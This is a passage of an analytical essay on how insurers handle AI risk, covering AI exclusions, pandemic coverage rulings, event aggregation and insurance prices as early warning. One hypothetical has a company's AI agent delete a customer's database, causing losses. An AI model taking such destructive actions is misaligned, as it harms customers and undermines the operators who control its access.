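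If Russia were responsible for another attack like NotPetya that significantly impaired Ukraine and also stopped a factory in New Jersey, the factory would have no cover under types 1 and 2. Type 3 would cover it if the attack was not part of a war. If the attack was part of a war between Russia and Ukraine, only type 4 would pay, and insurers at Lloyd's can now offer that cover only as a separate, express grant.

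These clauses reduce an insurer's losses in its worst possible year, but only if the insurer can show that a state was responsible for the attack. That is hard because attackers can work through other people's computers, copy another group's code or hire criminals. Under the model clauses that the Lloyd's Market Association published in November 2021, the view of the government where the damaged computers are located comes first, and it counts heavily if that government blames another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. The American and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and a government may have diplomatic reasons to blame nobody.

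Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reports that some observers expected the rule to increase disputes for this reason. Better AI would probably make the problem worse. Investigators can treat a very sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was involved, since few criminals have the skill. Once anyone can download a model that writes good exploits, sophistication is much weaker evidence of who was responsible.

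### The new AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three AI exclusions in January 2026. They amend liability policies, which pay when a business harms someone else. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes what each removes:

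| Form | Policy it amends | Cover removed if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This definition easily covers chatbots and coding agents, but it may not cover a system that only labels transactions as suspicious or normal, unless a court counts the label as a response.

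Insurers can choose whether to use the forms. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells the cover the forms remove. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, still didn't know how many insurers had adopted them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)).

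The insurer W. R. Berkley's exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and similar policies goes much further. It applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, calls Berkley's definition of AI extraordinarily broad because it includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Read literally, that definition covers even a spam filter. Leung and colleagues found that this exclusion would remove coverage for 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. They found that the ISO forms would remove only three, but they read those forms narrowly and expect them to exclude more in practice.

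Some insurers instead use a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss. If the invented policy with a $1 million limit had a $100,000 sublimit for AI, the most that 10,000 customers could claim for AI losses would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. This gives customers some protection and the insurer a firmer maximum, but they can still disagree about whether AI caused a loss. A customer with a $900,000 claim would receive $800,000 more by showing that AI wasn't the cause.

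### What RAND found in insurers' filings

In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, Romanosky and Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined how common each approach is. They read policy forms that insurers had filed with American state regulators, along with lawsuit records, AI incident databases and state laws. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes how they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them and those that do neither. An insurer can take different positions in different kinds of policy.

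Berkley is the clearest example of an insurer excluding AI losses. Its customers know they need protection elsewhere, but they may lose more cover than they expected. The exclusion leaves a company's directors without cover if investors sue them for exaggerating what the company's AI can do or for disclosing too little about it.

Insurers that expressly cover AI losses often name particular risks. AXA XL's cover for companies that build their own AI applications includes poisoned training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Coalition covers security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions that use deepfakes. Naming the losses makes the cover clearer to customers and lets the insurer charge for it, but the insurer also takes on the risk that many customers will claim at once.

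The largest group is insurers whose policies are silent on AI. RAND concludes that this silence leaves cover possible and makes disputes more likely. The group could be smaller than it appears. RAND counted it by elimination and had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions, and insurers can also sell specialist policies outside the market in which regulators review forms.

RAND also found that AI lawsuits and AI incidents mostly involve different problems. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer that relied only on the lawsuits to draft an exclusion would learn much more about how developers build models than about how the models cause harm in use.

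### Two tests of the wording

Leung and colleagues point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or only part of the background. The words "arising out of" might apply to some of these roles and not others. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, says no leading case has yet decided how far the AI exclusions reach.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to write an exploit and shuts down a chemical factory. The factory's largest loss will probably be its own lost income. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI. The ISO forms don't amend either type of policy, so they wouldn't reduce what the insurer pays on that claim.

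Suppose the shutdown also starts a fire that damages a neighbour's warehouse. The neighbour sues, and the factory turns to its general liability insurer, which has added CG 40 47. The wording doesn't require the policyholder to have used the AI. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Courts have also sometimes read "arising out of" broadly. The Appellate Division cites a New Jersey case in which an exclusion for claims arising out of employment barred coverage for a wrongful dismissal claim.

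The factory could answer with another case from the same ruling. Two merchant ships collided in 1918 while travelling in a wartime convoy. They would not have been in the convoy without the war, but the court attributed the loss to bad navigation and held that the war insurer didn't have to pay. On similar reasoning, a court could decide that the fire arose out of a crime and that the AI was merely one of the criminal's tools.

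The liability insurer also has to prove that AI wrote the exploit. The finished code may contain no sign of it, and the attacker is unlikely to testify. Proving it would be hard in the same way as proving that a state backed an attack, except that no government is likely to announce which tool the attacker used. The factory therefore has a good chance of keeping its cover. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion that applies only to the use of generative AI "by the insured". The factory's chance would be better under that wording.

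Suppose a software company's own AI agent deletes a customer's database. The agent writes code and responses, so it fits ISO's definition of generative AI, and its logs will probably show what it did. The loss clearly arises out of generative AI. But the standard American general liability policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it would probably not have paid for the deletion even without an AI exclusion. The claim belongs under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in technology services. Such a policy may well pay if it doesn't mention AI, but would not if it has an exclusion like Berkley's.

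CG 40 47 would matter if the deletion led to physical damage. If the database controlled a cold store and $500,000 of food spoiled, the general liability policy might have paid without the exclusion, which would probably remove that cover. The software company could argue that the real cause was an employee who gave the agent too much access. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover often depends on how a claimant frames the case, so this argument might help if the customer sued over careless supervision. It would still be weak here, since the agent carried out the deletion.

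| Loss | Insurance most likely to apply | Likely effect of CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's lost income | Cyber or property | None |
| The neighbour's fire damage | General liability | Disputed, and hard for the insurer to prove |
| The customer's deleted data | Technology errors and omissions | None |
| The customer's spoiled food | General liability | Cover probably removed |

The exclusion is thus most useful to an insurer when the policyholder's own AI causes physical harm, and least useful when a jump in capability helps criminals.

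### Does an exclusion make the rest of the policy easier to price?

Lam argues that if underwriters couldn't exclude a risk they don't understand, they might refuse the customer altogether. Verisk supplies the exclusion forms, but courts have accepted similar reasoning about war. In a case over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, New Jersey judges said that war exclusions exist because insurers cannot evaluate the risks of war or find a sound basis for the premium.

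A hypothetical liability policy shows how much an exclusion could help. Claims unrelated to AI cost the insurer an average of $2,000 a year. AI adds $500 in an ordinary year and $3,000 in a year with a jump in capability. Without an exclusion, the expected loss is $2,500 or $5,000, depending on whether a jump happens, which the insurer can't predict. If the exclusion always worked, the expected loss would be $2,000 in both years. If the insurer thought there was an 80% chance that courts would uphold the exclusion, the figures would be $2,100 and $2,600, before legal costs. The difference between the two years would then be $500 instead of $2,500.

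However, that average doesn't show a new kind of accumulation. Thousands of customers may have the same wording, and one high court ruling could settle its meaning for many of them, as later happened with pandemic claims in Britain. With 10,000 such policies, the insurer would have a four-in-five chance of owing nothing for AI after a jump and a one-in-five chance of owing $30 million that it hadn't charged for. RAND lists a related danger called legal shock, in which a ruling suddenly makes a common use of AI grounds for lawsuits against many companies. Courts in different states may interpret the same wording differently, which would spread an American insurer's risk but prolong its uncertainty.

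The insurer could charge for the chance of losing in court. The Appellate Division quotes an earlier judgment that insurers should expect courts to read exclusions narrowly and should set premiums accordingly. But to set that charge after a jump in AI capability, the insurer would have to estimate the AI losses, which it had added the exclusion to avoid doing.

When an exclusion succeeds in removing cover for a loss, the customer bears that loss. The law firm Fenwick warns that when insurers narrow cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies separately, a company can buy all four and find that none pays for an AI failure. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a financial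 interest in the issue, because brokers earn money when customers can buy cover, but the factory and database examples support Doyle's concern.

CSIS goes further and argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. In its view, insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards for safe use. That fairly describes Berkley's exclusion but overstates the effect of the ISO forms, which are optional and don't apply to cyber and professional policies. An exclusion also doesn't reward careful companies, since it removes the same cover whether or not a company tests its AI thoroughly.

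Abraham and Sharkey find silent cover for AI reassuring, and customers have reason to agree if the policies pay. But if a jump in capability made AI claims much more frequent, liability insurers would be paying for a risk that few of them had included in their prices, as property insurers were in 2017.

Competition may keep many policies silent on AI for some time. McMullin expects some insurers to avoid broad exclusions because they would make policies less attractive to customers, and others to cover AI for an extra premium. AI is also harder to separate from ordinary business than cyber attacks were. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC told Insurance Insider, in *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, that insurers could "wall that off" when dealing with silent cyber, but he expects silent AI to be a much deeper problem. If most office work involves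 AI, excluding everything connected with it would leave little cover worth buying.

Cyber insurers have less room to use exclusions because their customers buy policies to cover attacks. Fenwick finds that cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and that some insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover AI-driven attacks. Even if every liability insurer adopted the ISO forms, a cyber insurer would owe the same claims after a jump in AI hacking ability.

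## What the pandemic disputes show about losses nobody priced

NotPetya led to a few very large disputes over what policies meant. Covid-19 led to many more disputes, because governments closed businesses across whole countries within days. In Britain, cover was in doubt for up to 370,000 policyholders, who held some 700 kinds of policy from more than 60 insurers, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

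Business interruption cover usually pays for income lost after physical damage, such as a fire. Many British policies had extensions that required no damage. Some paid if a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, broke out near the business. Others paid if the authorities stopped the business from using its premises. These clauses suit local events, such as food poisoning at one hotel or a police cordon around one street. Few hotels have an outbreak in the same month, so an insurer can pool the risk, but a lockdown can give nearly every policyholder a claim on the same day.

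Trout says business interruption insurers didn't foresee long lockdowns and hadn't priced them at all. Many also thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

### Why one local case was enough

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, agreed with eight insurers to bring a test case on 21 sample policy wordings. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2021.

The disease clauses typically covered losses resulting from a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same lockdown without the local cases. They were relying on the "but for" test, under which one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The test usually gives sensible answers, but here insurers could have made the same argument about one area after another, and hardly any local outbreak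 would have counted as a cause of the lockdown.

Suppose a government will order a lockdown at 1,000 cases, and the count reaches 1,500. No single case is sufficient to trigger the lockdown, or necessary, since the other 1,499 would be enough. Together, the cases still cause it. The official summary of the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) explains that the "but for" test is inadequate in situations like this.

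The majority agreed with the insurers that each person's illness was a separate occurrence and that only illnesses inside the radius counted. But the court held that every case in the country by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure, so a business needed only one case within its 25-mile radius. The insurers also wanted to weigh the many cases outside the radius against the few inside it, but the court rejected this approach as unworkable and unreasonable.

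Businesses found prevention-of-access clauses harder to use, because they had to show that every element of the clause had happened in the right order. The lower court had counted only restrictions with the force of law, but the Supreme Court also accepted clear, mandatory instructions. It held that a business could claim if it lost the use of a distinct part of its premises, so a restaurant reduced to selling takeaways might claim for its dining room.

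The court also increased the size of many claims. Insurers work out lost income by estimating what the business would have earned without the interruption. Suppose a pub normally makes £50,000 a month, but would have made £15,000 if it had stayed open while frightened customers stayed at home. Insurers using their own approach would have paid £15,000. The court held that they could adjust only for circumstances unconnected with Covid-19, so they would have to pay £50,000.

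A 2010 precedent supported the insurers. After a hurricane damaged a New Orleans hotel, its owner claimed for lost income, and the insurer argued successfully that the hotel would have lost guests anyway because of the damage to the rest of the city. The Supreme Court overruled that decision. Two of the judges who overruled it had helped to make it, Lord Leggatt as an arbitrator and Lord Hamblen as the judge who heard the appeal. An insurer that read the law correctly in 2019 and priced its policies accordingly could still have owed more than it expected.

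By March 2023, insurers had paid £1.41 billion to settle 36,904 claims and £295 million towards another 1,074, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). Settled claims averaged about £38,000 and part-payments on unsettled claims about £275,000, which suggests that the largest claims were taking longest. About 5,000 businesses with accepted claims had still received nothing two years after the Supreme Court's ruling. The £1.7 billion total excludes contracts for large risks.

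### Why American insurers mostly won

American policyholders mostly lost their pandemic claims in court. Their policies generally required "direct physical loss or damage" to property, and most federal judges took this to mean a tangible change that routine cleaning couldn't fix.

The University of Pennsylvania tracks lawsuits over insurance coverage for COVID-19 losses. By mid-December 2021, insurers had won more than 95% of 570 federal rulings on whether to dismiss a case early, and more than 76% of 176 in state courts, according to tracker figures in JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*. The tracker had counted about 2,227 lawsuits by the end of February 2022, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *COVID-19 Coverage Litigation*.

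Crowell & Moring's *The Biggest COVID-19 Business Interruption Rulings of 2022* (2023) reports that every federal appeals court to rule had also sided with insurers, as had the highest courts of nine states in 2022, beginning with Massachusetts. Vermont's supreme court, however, allowed a claim to proceed, according to Anderson Kill (2022), a law firm that represents policyholders. The firm also says that 17% of policies had no broad virus exclusion. In 2024, North Carolina's supreme court ruled for a group of restaurants in *North State Deli v Cincinnati*, holding that a government order stopping owners from using their property could be a direct physical loss.

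Many rulings weren't independent. The Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker describes a federal court in Texas that took its reasoning from other Covid-19 decisions while an appeal was pending. When judges borrow each other's reasoning, an insurer can't count on losing some cases and winning others.

The British and American courts were mostly answering different questions, since the British test case concerned clauses that did not require physical damage. American insurers hadn't charged for a pandemic either, but they were protected because their policies required physical loss or damage. Cyber insurers would not have that protection, because their policies pay when computer systems stop working, even if nothing is physically damaged.

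### One occurrence or 760

Even when a policy clearly covered the pandemic, the amount the insurer owed could depend on how the losses were counted. Stonegate, which runs about 760 British pubs, bars and restaurants, put its losses at more than £1.1 billion, according to the law firm Stewarts. Its insurers accepted that they had to pay something, but the policy paid at most £2.5 million for disease-related losses connected with "a single occurrence". If each venue's losses had counted separately, the average of about £1.4 million per venue would have been under the limit.

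The insurers pleaded 19 versions of the single occurrence. Their first choice was any one case of Covid-19 in the country. They argued that if every case was a cause of the lockdown, as the Supreme Court had said, all of Stonegate's losses were connected with each case. Butcher (2022), in *Stonegate Pub Company Limited v MS Amlin Corporate Member Limited*, found this initially plausible but rejected it. The cases had caused the lockdown only because there were so many, and an informed observer would not have picked out any one of them.

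The insurers also proposed the start of the pandemic in Wuhan as the event linking the losses. Butcher accepted that the first human infections there were an occurrence, but did not group the losses around them. In a parallel case about the restaurant company Various Eateries, the Court of Appeal also declined to group losses around Wuhan, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Aggregation and Covid-19* (2024).

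Butcher chose the government's closure instructions of 20 March 2020. The barristers' chambers 7KBW reports that this made Stonegate's losses from the first lockdown a single loss, capped at £2.5 million. The insurers had already paid that amount, and the judge found only two events that triggered payments, according to Claims Journal (2022). Stonegate had separate cover of up to £15 million for some extra costs, but the ruling left most of its claim uncovered.

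Breese reports in *Covid-19 business interruption insurance examined again by the Court of Appeal* that Stonegate later settled, as did the bakery chain Greggs in another parallel case. In the Various Eateries case, the Court of Appeal dismissed both sides' appeals in January 2024, so the restaurant company could not count each of its premises separately. Lord Justice Males, who gave the main judgment, would himself have treated the arrival of Covid-19 in Britain as a single occurrence, according to Bird & Bird's *Various Eateries Trading Ltd v Allianz Insurance Plc*. Two judges could therefore identify different occurrences from the same facts, which makes it hard for an underwriter to predict how many a court will count.

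In 2026, courts were still deciding what insurers owed for pandemic losses. Carter Perry Bailey's *Reinsurance Round-Up* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously allowed insurers to reduce their payouts by the amount of taxpayer-funded furlough payments, which had covered part of businesses' wage costs.

### Whether a catastrophe has to be sudden

Insurers and their reinsurers then argued over the same losses. Covéa had insured many children's nurseries, which closed on 20 March 2020 and stayed closed until July (4 Pump Court, *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance*, 2024). Covéa claimed about £69.3 million from its reinsurers, including UnipolSai (Casemine, *Unipolsai Assicurazioni Spa v Covéa Insurance Plc*). The reinsurance covered losses arising from "one catastrophe" and limited each event to 168 consecutive hours (one week) (Stewarts, *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19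 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract*).

The reinsurers argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden or violent and capable of causing physical damage, according to Insurance Business' *Court affirms COVID-19 BI claims as "catastrophe" in reinsurance*. The Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2024, noting that the contract listed dangers that need not be sudden or violent. But it accepted the arbitrators' finding that the outbreak had begun suddenly, with infections growing exponentially in early March 2020. The decision leaves some doubt about whether a disaster that builds up over a year would count as a catastrophe.

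UnipolSai also wanted to count only the income that nurseries lost during the chosen week. For a nursery closed for 15 weeks, this would have removed more than nine-tenths of the loss. The court held instead that the whole loss occurred when the nursery closed. 7KBW's *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance Plc* says the judges were unanimous.

A second reinsurance case shows how much money can depend on how events are counted. An arm of W. R. Berkley, the insurer with the broad AI exclusion, had settled claims for 174 conferences, sports fixtures and other gatherings cancelled in England and six American states. Its reinsurance had a $1 million deductible for each event. The reinsurers said that each cancelled gathering was an event, so only 40 losses, worth about $37.5 million, exceeded the deductible. Berkley said that the events were the seven governments' restrictions, which made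 its claim about $177 million. Waksman (2026) found for Berkley, according to 7KBW's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited*. The figures come from the judgment, *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors*.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 20 customers, each with 50 shops. A single disaster costs every shop $100,000, for a total of $100 million. Each customer's policy has a $20,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per occurrence. For each event, reinsurance covers up to $50 million of the insurer's losses above the first $10 million.

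| Customer's losses count as | Reinsurance counts | Customers receive | Reinsurer pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One occurrence | One event | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| One occurrence | 20 events, one per customer | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million |
| 50 occurrences, one per shop | One event | $80 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 50 occurrences, one per shop | 20 events, one per customer | $80 million | Nothing | $80 million |

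The insurer's share ranges from $10 million to $80 million, although the disaster is the same in every row. An insurer that had predicted the damage perfectly could still have set aside far too little money.

### Recognised and unimagined risks

Life insurers had much less trouble with the pandemic. They use records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths to expect, and European capital rules require them to allow for a pandemic. Trout says they came through Covid-19 fairly well, and sees this as evidence that insurers price risks they recognise ("known unknowns") better than risks they haven't thought of ("unknown unknowns").

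The record of nuclear insurers supports the first half of that view, because their estimate of accident rates proved better than the government's. A 1981 study used their premiums to estimate that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the rate in a government-commissioned report was once in 20,000 years.

Life insurers had advantages over business interruption insurers besides modelling, so the comparison between them is less clear-cut. A life policy pays a fixed sum when the customer dies, so there is little to dispute about radiuses, physical damage or the number of events. Covid-19 also killed mostly older people, and many people let their life cover end when they retire.

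Business insurers had partly anticipated a pandemic, since they had sold cover for notifiable diseases. One policy for a hotel group even excluded "atypical pneumonia". According to Carter Perry Bailey, a judge ruled in 2026 that the term didn't include Covid-19. These insurers had not foreseen that governments would respond to a disease by closing businesses nationwide for months. Trout adds, in their defence, that governments and markets were just as surprised.

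A capability jump is now a recognised risk in cyber insurance, as CyberCube's estimates show. But cyber insurers have nothing like the life insurers' records of past epidemics, so they can recognise the risk and still not know how much to charge for it.

Other effects of a jump could still surprise insurers, particularly the response to it. If government negotiations like those over Fable 5 kept a widely used model offline for several months, the result would resemble a lockdown more than a hack, and insurers might not know which of their policies covered it.

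### The same flaw at thousands of companies

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a common file-transfer program, and three criminal gangs exploit the flaw to attack 6,000 companies over six weeks. An insurer with 10,000 cyber policies covers 600 of those companies and owes each of them $100,000. It owes $60 million in total, but collects only $40 million in premiums for the whole year.

For each event, the insurer's reinsurance pays up to $20 million of losses above the first $5 million, and the insurer can claim for several events. The gangs attack 20 customers in the first week, then 80, 200, 180, 80 and 40 in the next five. Each gang attacks 200 customers in total.

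| What counts as an event | Number of events | Reinsurer pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole six weeks | 1 | $20 million | $40 million |
| Each week | 6 | $34 million | $26 million |
| Each gang's attacks | 3 | $45 million | $15 million |
| Each company attacked | 600 | Nothing | $60 million |

The insurer does best if the losses count as three events. If they count as one event, it soon reaches the reinsurance limit, and if they count as 600, no single loss is large enough for the reinsurer to pay.

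The pandemic rulings give some idea of which count an English court might choose. No single intrusion stands out from the other 599, so a judge following Butcher would probably not group all the losses around one of them. The flaw may have been in the program for years, which makes it more a state of affairs than an occurrence. Its discovery happened at a particular time and place, but, as with the first infections in Wuhan, many other people's decisions came between it and the losses. The publication of working attack code on a particular day would be closer to the closure instructions, but those required businesses to close, whereas each gang could decide whether to use the code. A court might therefore prefer to treat each gang's attacks as one event.

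Butcher held that the test for business interruption insurance is what a reasonable person in the policyholder's position would have known soon after the losses began, because the insurance is meant to pay out quickly. In the weeks after a cyber attack, investigators may not know how many gangs are involved or whether AI found the flaw, so an insurer's count could differ from the one the full facts would support.

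The Supreme Court's reasoning on causes in the FCA case could also help some customers. Suppose the program's maker shuts it down for everyone after hundreds of intrusions, and a customer's policy covers income lost because of an intrusion into its own systems. The insurer could argue that the shutdown would have happened even without that intrusion. The customer could reply, using the court's reasoning, that its intrusion was one of many equally effective causes. The reply's success would depend on the policy's wording, and a customer with no intrusion could not make this argument.

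The comparison with the pandemic has limits. A lockdown closed careful and careless businesses alike, but a company that patched the program in the first week might escape the attack, so the insurer can reduce its losses by warning customers. Cyber insurers have also sold cover for attacks deliberately, and can define an event in advance in their policies and reinsurance. But cyber losses can be harder to date. A nursery's loss clearly began on the day it closed, while an intruder may enter a network in the first week, steal data in the third and shut down the system in the sixth. A clause that groups losses by week could assign that claim to any of those three weeks.

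## Whether insurance prices can give early warning

Even if insurers can't work out the right price for a capability jump, a change in their prices might warn other people that one is under way. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to notice danger early. A useful warning signal has to pass four tests:

- It moves before the harm, early enough for someone to act.
- It moves when the risk moves.
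- It stays still when the risk does.
- It shows what moved it, so that people know how to respond.

Governments could watch premiums, the yields on catastrophe bonds, new exclusions and withdrawals of cover, or the claims insurers receive. The best evidence for premiums comes from nuclear power.

### Reading a probability out of a premium

Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, produced the estimate of one serious accident in 400 years of reactor operation. That is fifty times the rate in the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as the Rasmussen report after its director. They worked backwards from insurance premiums, on behalf of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. Rearranged, their formula is:

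Probability of a maximum loss = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of claims costs from maximum losses ÷ (maximum payment × A)

A stands for everything else that affects the premium, such as investment income, refunds and payment for bearing risk. It equals 1 if these have no net effect.

For one kind of property insurance, reactor owners paid between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of cover. Expenses took about 30% of the premium, and maximum losses made up about 75% of claims costs. If A is 1, the annual probability of a maximum loss at the lowest premium is $1 million × 0.70 × 0.75 ÷ $300 million, or 1 in 571. At the highest premium, it is 1 in 327.

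The answer depends heavily on A. In their estimates, Chernick and colleagues assumed that insurers charged nothing extra for bearing risk, partly because the worst accident would have cost a group of large American insurers only about 4% of a year's profits. If insurers had charged twice their expected losses, the probabilities would be half as high. For a mutual owned by power companies, a single premium was consistent with probabilities from 1 in 277 to 1 in 2,173, depending on whether the mutual planned to collect more money from its members after an accident.

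Trout presents the 1-in-400 figure as the insurers' estimate of core damage and says later events proved it more accurate than the government's. The original study supports a weaker claim, because it estimated the chance of a very large insured loss, which can happen without a meltdown. It also warns that the two figures are not strictly comparable. The premiums date from 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then American reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident, so an estimate of 1 in 400 took little foresight.

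Premiums from before the accident are better evidence. In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, the economist Wood describes an estimate that the insurance regulator Herbert Denenberg gave in 1973 at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Insurers charged $1,000 for each $1 million in the top layer of liability cover. Expenses took 42%, leaving $580 for claims, which implies a chance of about 1 in 1,700 that a year's damage would reach that layer.

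Wood applied the same method to the lower layer of coverage that matched the $25 million in damage claims from Three Mile Island, and estimated the chance of an accident that size at about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year. The Rasmussen report implied 1 in 33,000. The chance of at least one such accident in the first 500 reactor-years was 38% on the insurers' figure and 1.5% on the Rasmussen figure. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one fits the insurers' prices far better than the report's estimate.

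However, those prices may have reflected the cost of capital as much as the risk. The general manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, which is exactly what the top layer cost. Insurers would have charged that minimum even if an accident were ten times less likely. The lower layer cost $1,625. If $1,000 of that paid for capital, the implied risk falls from 1 in 1,060 to about 1 in 2,800, which is still much closer to what happened than 1 in 33,000.

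### When the risk fell

The nuclear record also shows how premiums behaved when the risk changed. Researchers can track that risk by estimating how likely each near miss was to have ended in core damage. The NRC (1982) reported one such estimate of between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, based largely on Three Mile Island and two earlier incidents. This range includes the insurers' 1 in 400. But according to the NRC (1983), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, said the estimate was thirty times too high. The institute had allowed for safety improvements since the accidents. It had also counted extra years of operation without counting the near misses in them, which made the rate look lower.

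*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) used near misses to track changes in the risk of such an accident. NRC staff found that the risk had fallen substantially since the 1970s. They trusted the direction of the change but warned that the absolute level was very uncertain. Trout cites the report as support for the insurers' figure, although it never mentions insurance.

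Liability premiums, however, rose. They averaged about $380,000 per reactor in 1981 and, according to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), about $800,000 by 1987, although the coverage limit was still $160 million. Inflation explains some of the increase, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 may have raised insurers' estimates of how much an accident could cost. Accidents were not becoming more likely.

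Dubin and Rothwell calculated that the 1987 premium implied an accident probability at least thirty times the regulator's estimate. They concluded that insurers saw much more risk than the regulator did, had very high administrative costs, or both. An outsider looking only at the premium couldn't tell which. Nuclear premiums may have been a better guide to the level of risk than the government's study, but they were a poor guide to whether that risk was rising or falling, which matters more for a warning.

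### Cyber premiums after Mythos

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, cyber insurance prices kept falling in many markets and stayed roughly flat in the United States, so they did not signal a jump in hacking ability.

Insurers could reply that their prices are supposed to follow claims, and that a better hacking model may not cause claims for months, if at all. Flat prices could then be right for insurers without helping a government judge the model. A government reassured by them would be confusing the risk to insurers with the risk to everyone, including the many companies without cyber insurance.

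Insurers also mostly learn about new capabilities from the companies that develop AI and the groups that test it. Anthropic published its results for Mythos in April, Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and CyberCube used the news to produce estimates for insurers. Insurers could only adjust premiums after that, at the next renewal, and a price index would show the change later still. A government could learn about Mythos directly from the test results. Prices could reflect insurers' judgement of how much money the new capability might cost, but they would rarely give earlier warning.

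Some risks have no separate price, including most of the AI risk that insurers carry under silent cover. American terrorism cover had the same problem before September 2001, because insurers usually charged nothing extra for it. Trout notes that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars caused little reaction. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, but only after the attacks of 11 September.

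### What a price rise would mean

Bayes' rule shows how much an outsider could learn from a sharp rise in premiums. In this invented example, a capability jump happens in 10% of years. Prices rise sharply in 60% of the years with a jump and in 25% of the others. Over 1,000 such years, the results would be:

| | Sharp price rise | No sharp rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No jump | 225 | 675 | 900 |
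| Total | 285 | 715 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 285 price rises come in a year with a jump, so the chance of a jump in a year when prices rise is about 21%. That is twice the usual chance and might justify a closer look, but nearly four in five rises are false alarms. Prices also do not rise in 40 of the 100 years with a jump.

The example overstates the value of price rises as a warning, because it counts a rise at any time in the year. If half of the 60 correct alarms came only after claims had surged, 30 of the remaining 255 alarms would be correct. A price rise before the claims would then put the chance of a jump at 12%, barely above the initial 10%.

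False alarms are common because premiums depend on more than expected claims. Premiums can rise because a bad hurricane season has used up insurers' capital or a competitor has left the market. Insurers may add a larger ambiguity loading because they have become less sure of the risk, even if their best estimate hasn't changed. Competition can also hide a real increase in risk by keeping premiums down.

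An observer could remove some false alarms by comparing cyber prices with those of other commercial insurance. If only cyber prices rise, a general shortage of capital is an unlikely cause. Suppose this comparison cut false alarms from 25% of ordinary years to 10% without missing any more jumps. The probability of a jump, given a rise in prices, would then be 40%. The comparison wouldn't remove false alarms caused by the ambiguity loading, since a frightening announcement about hacking could raise the loading for cyber insurance alone.

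### Catastrophe bond yields

Catastrophe bonds have an advantage as a signal because investors can trade them between issue and maturity, so their prices can respond to news within days. An insurer usually has to wait for renewal to reprice a policy. A bond's yield combines the return on safe investments with a spread that pays investors for the risk of a disaster, and only the spread could provide information about AI.

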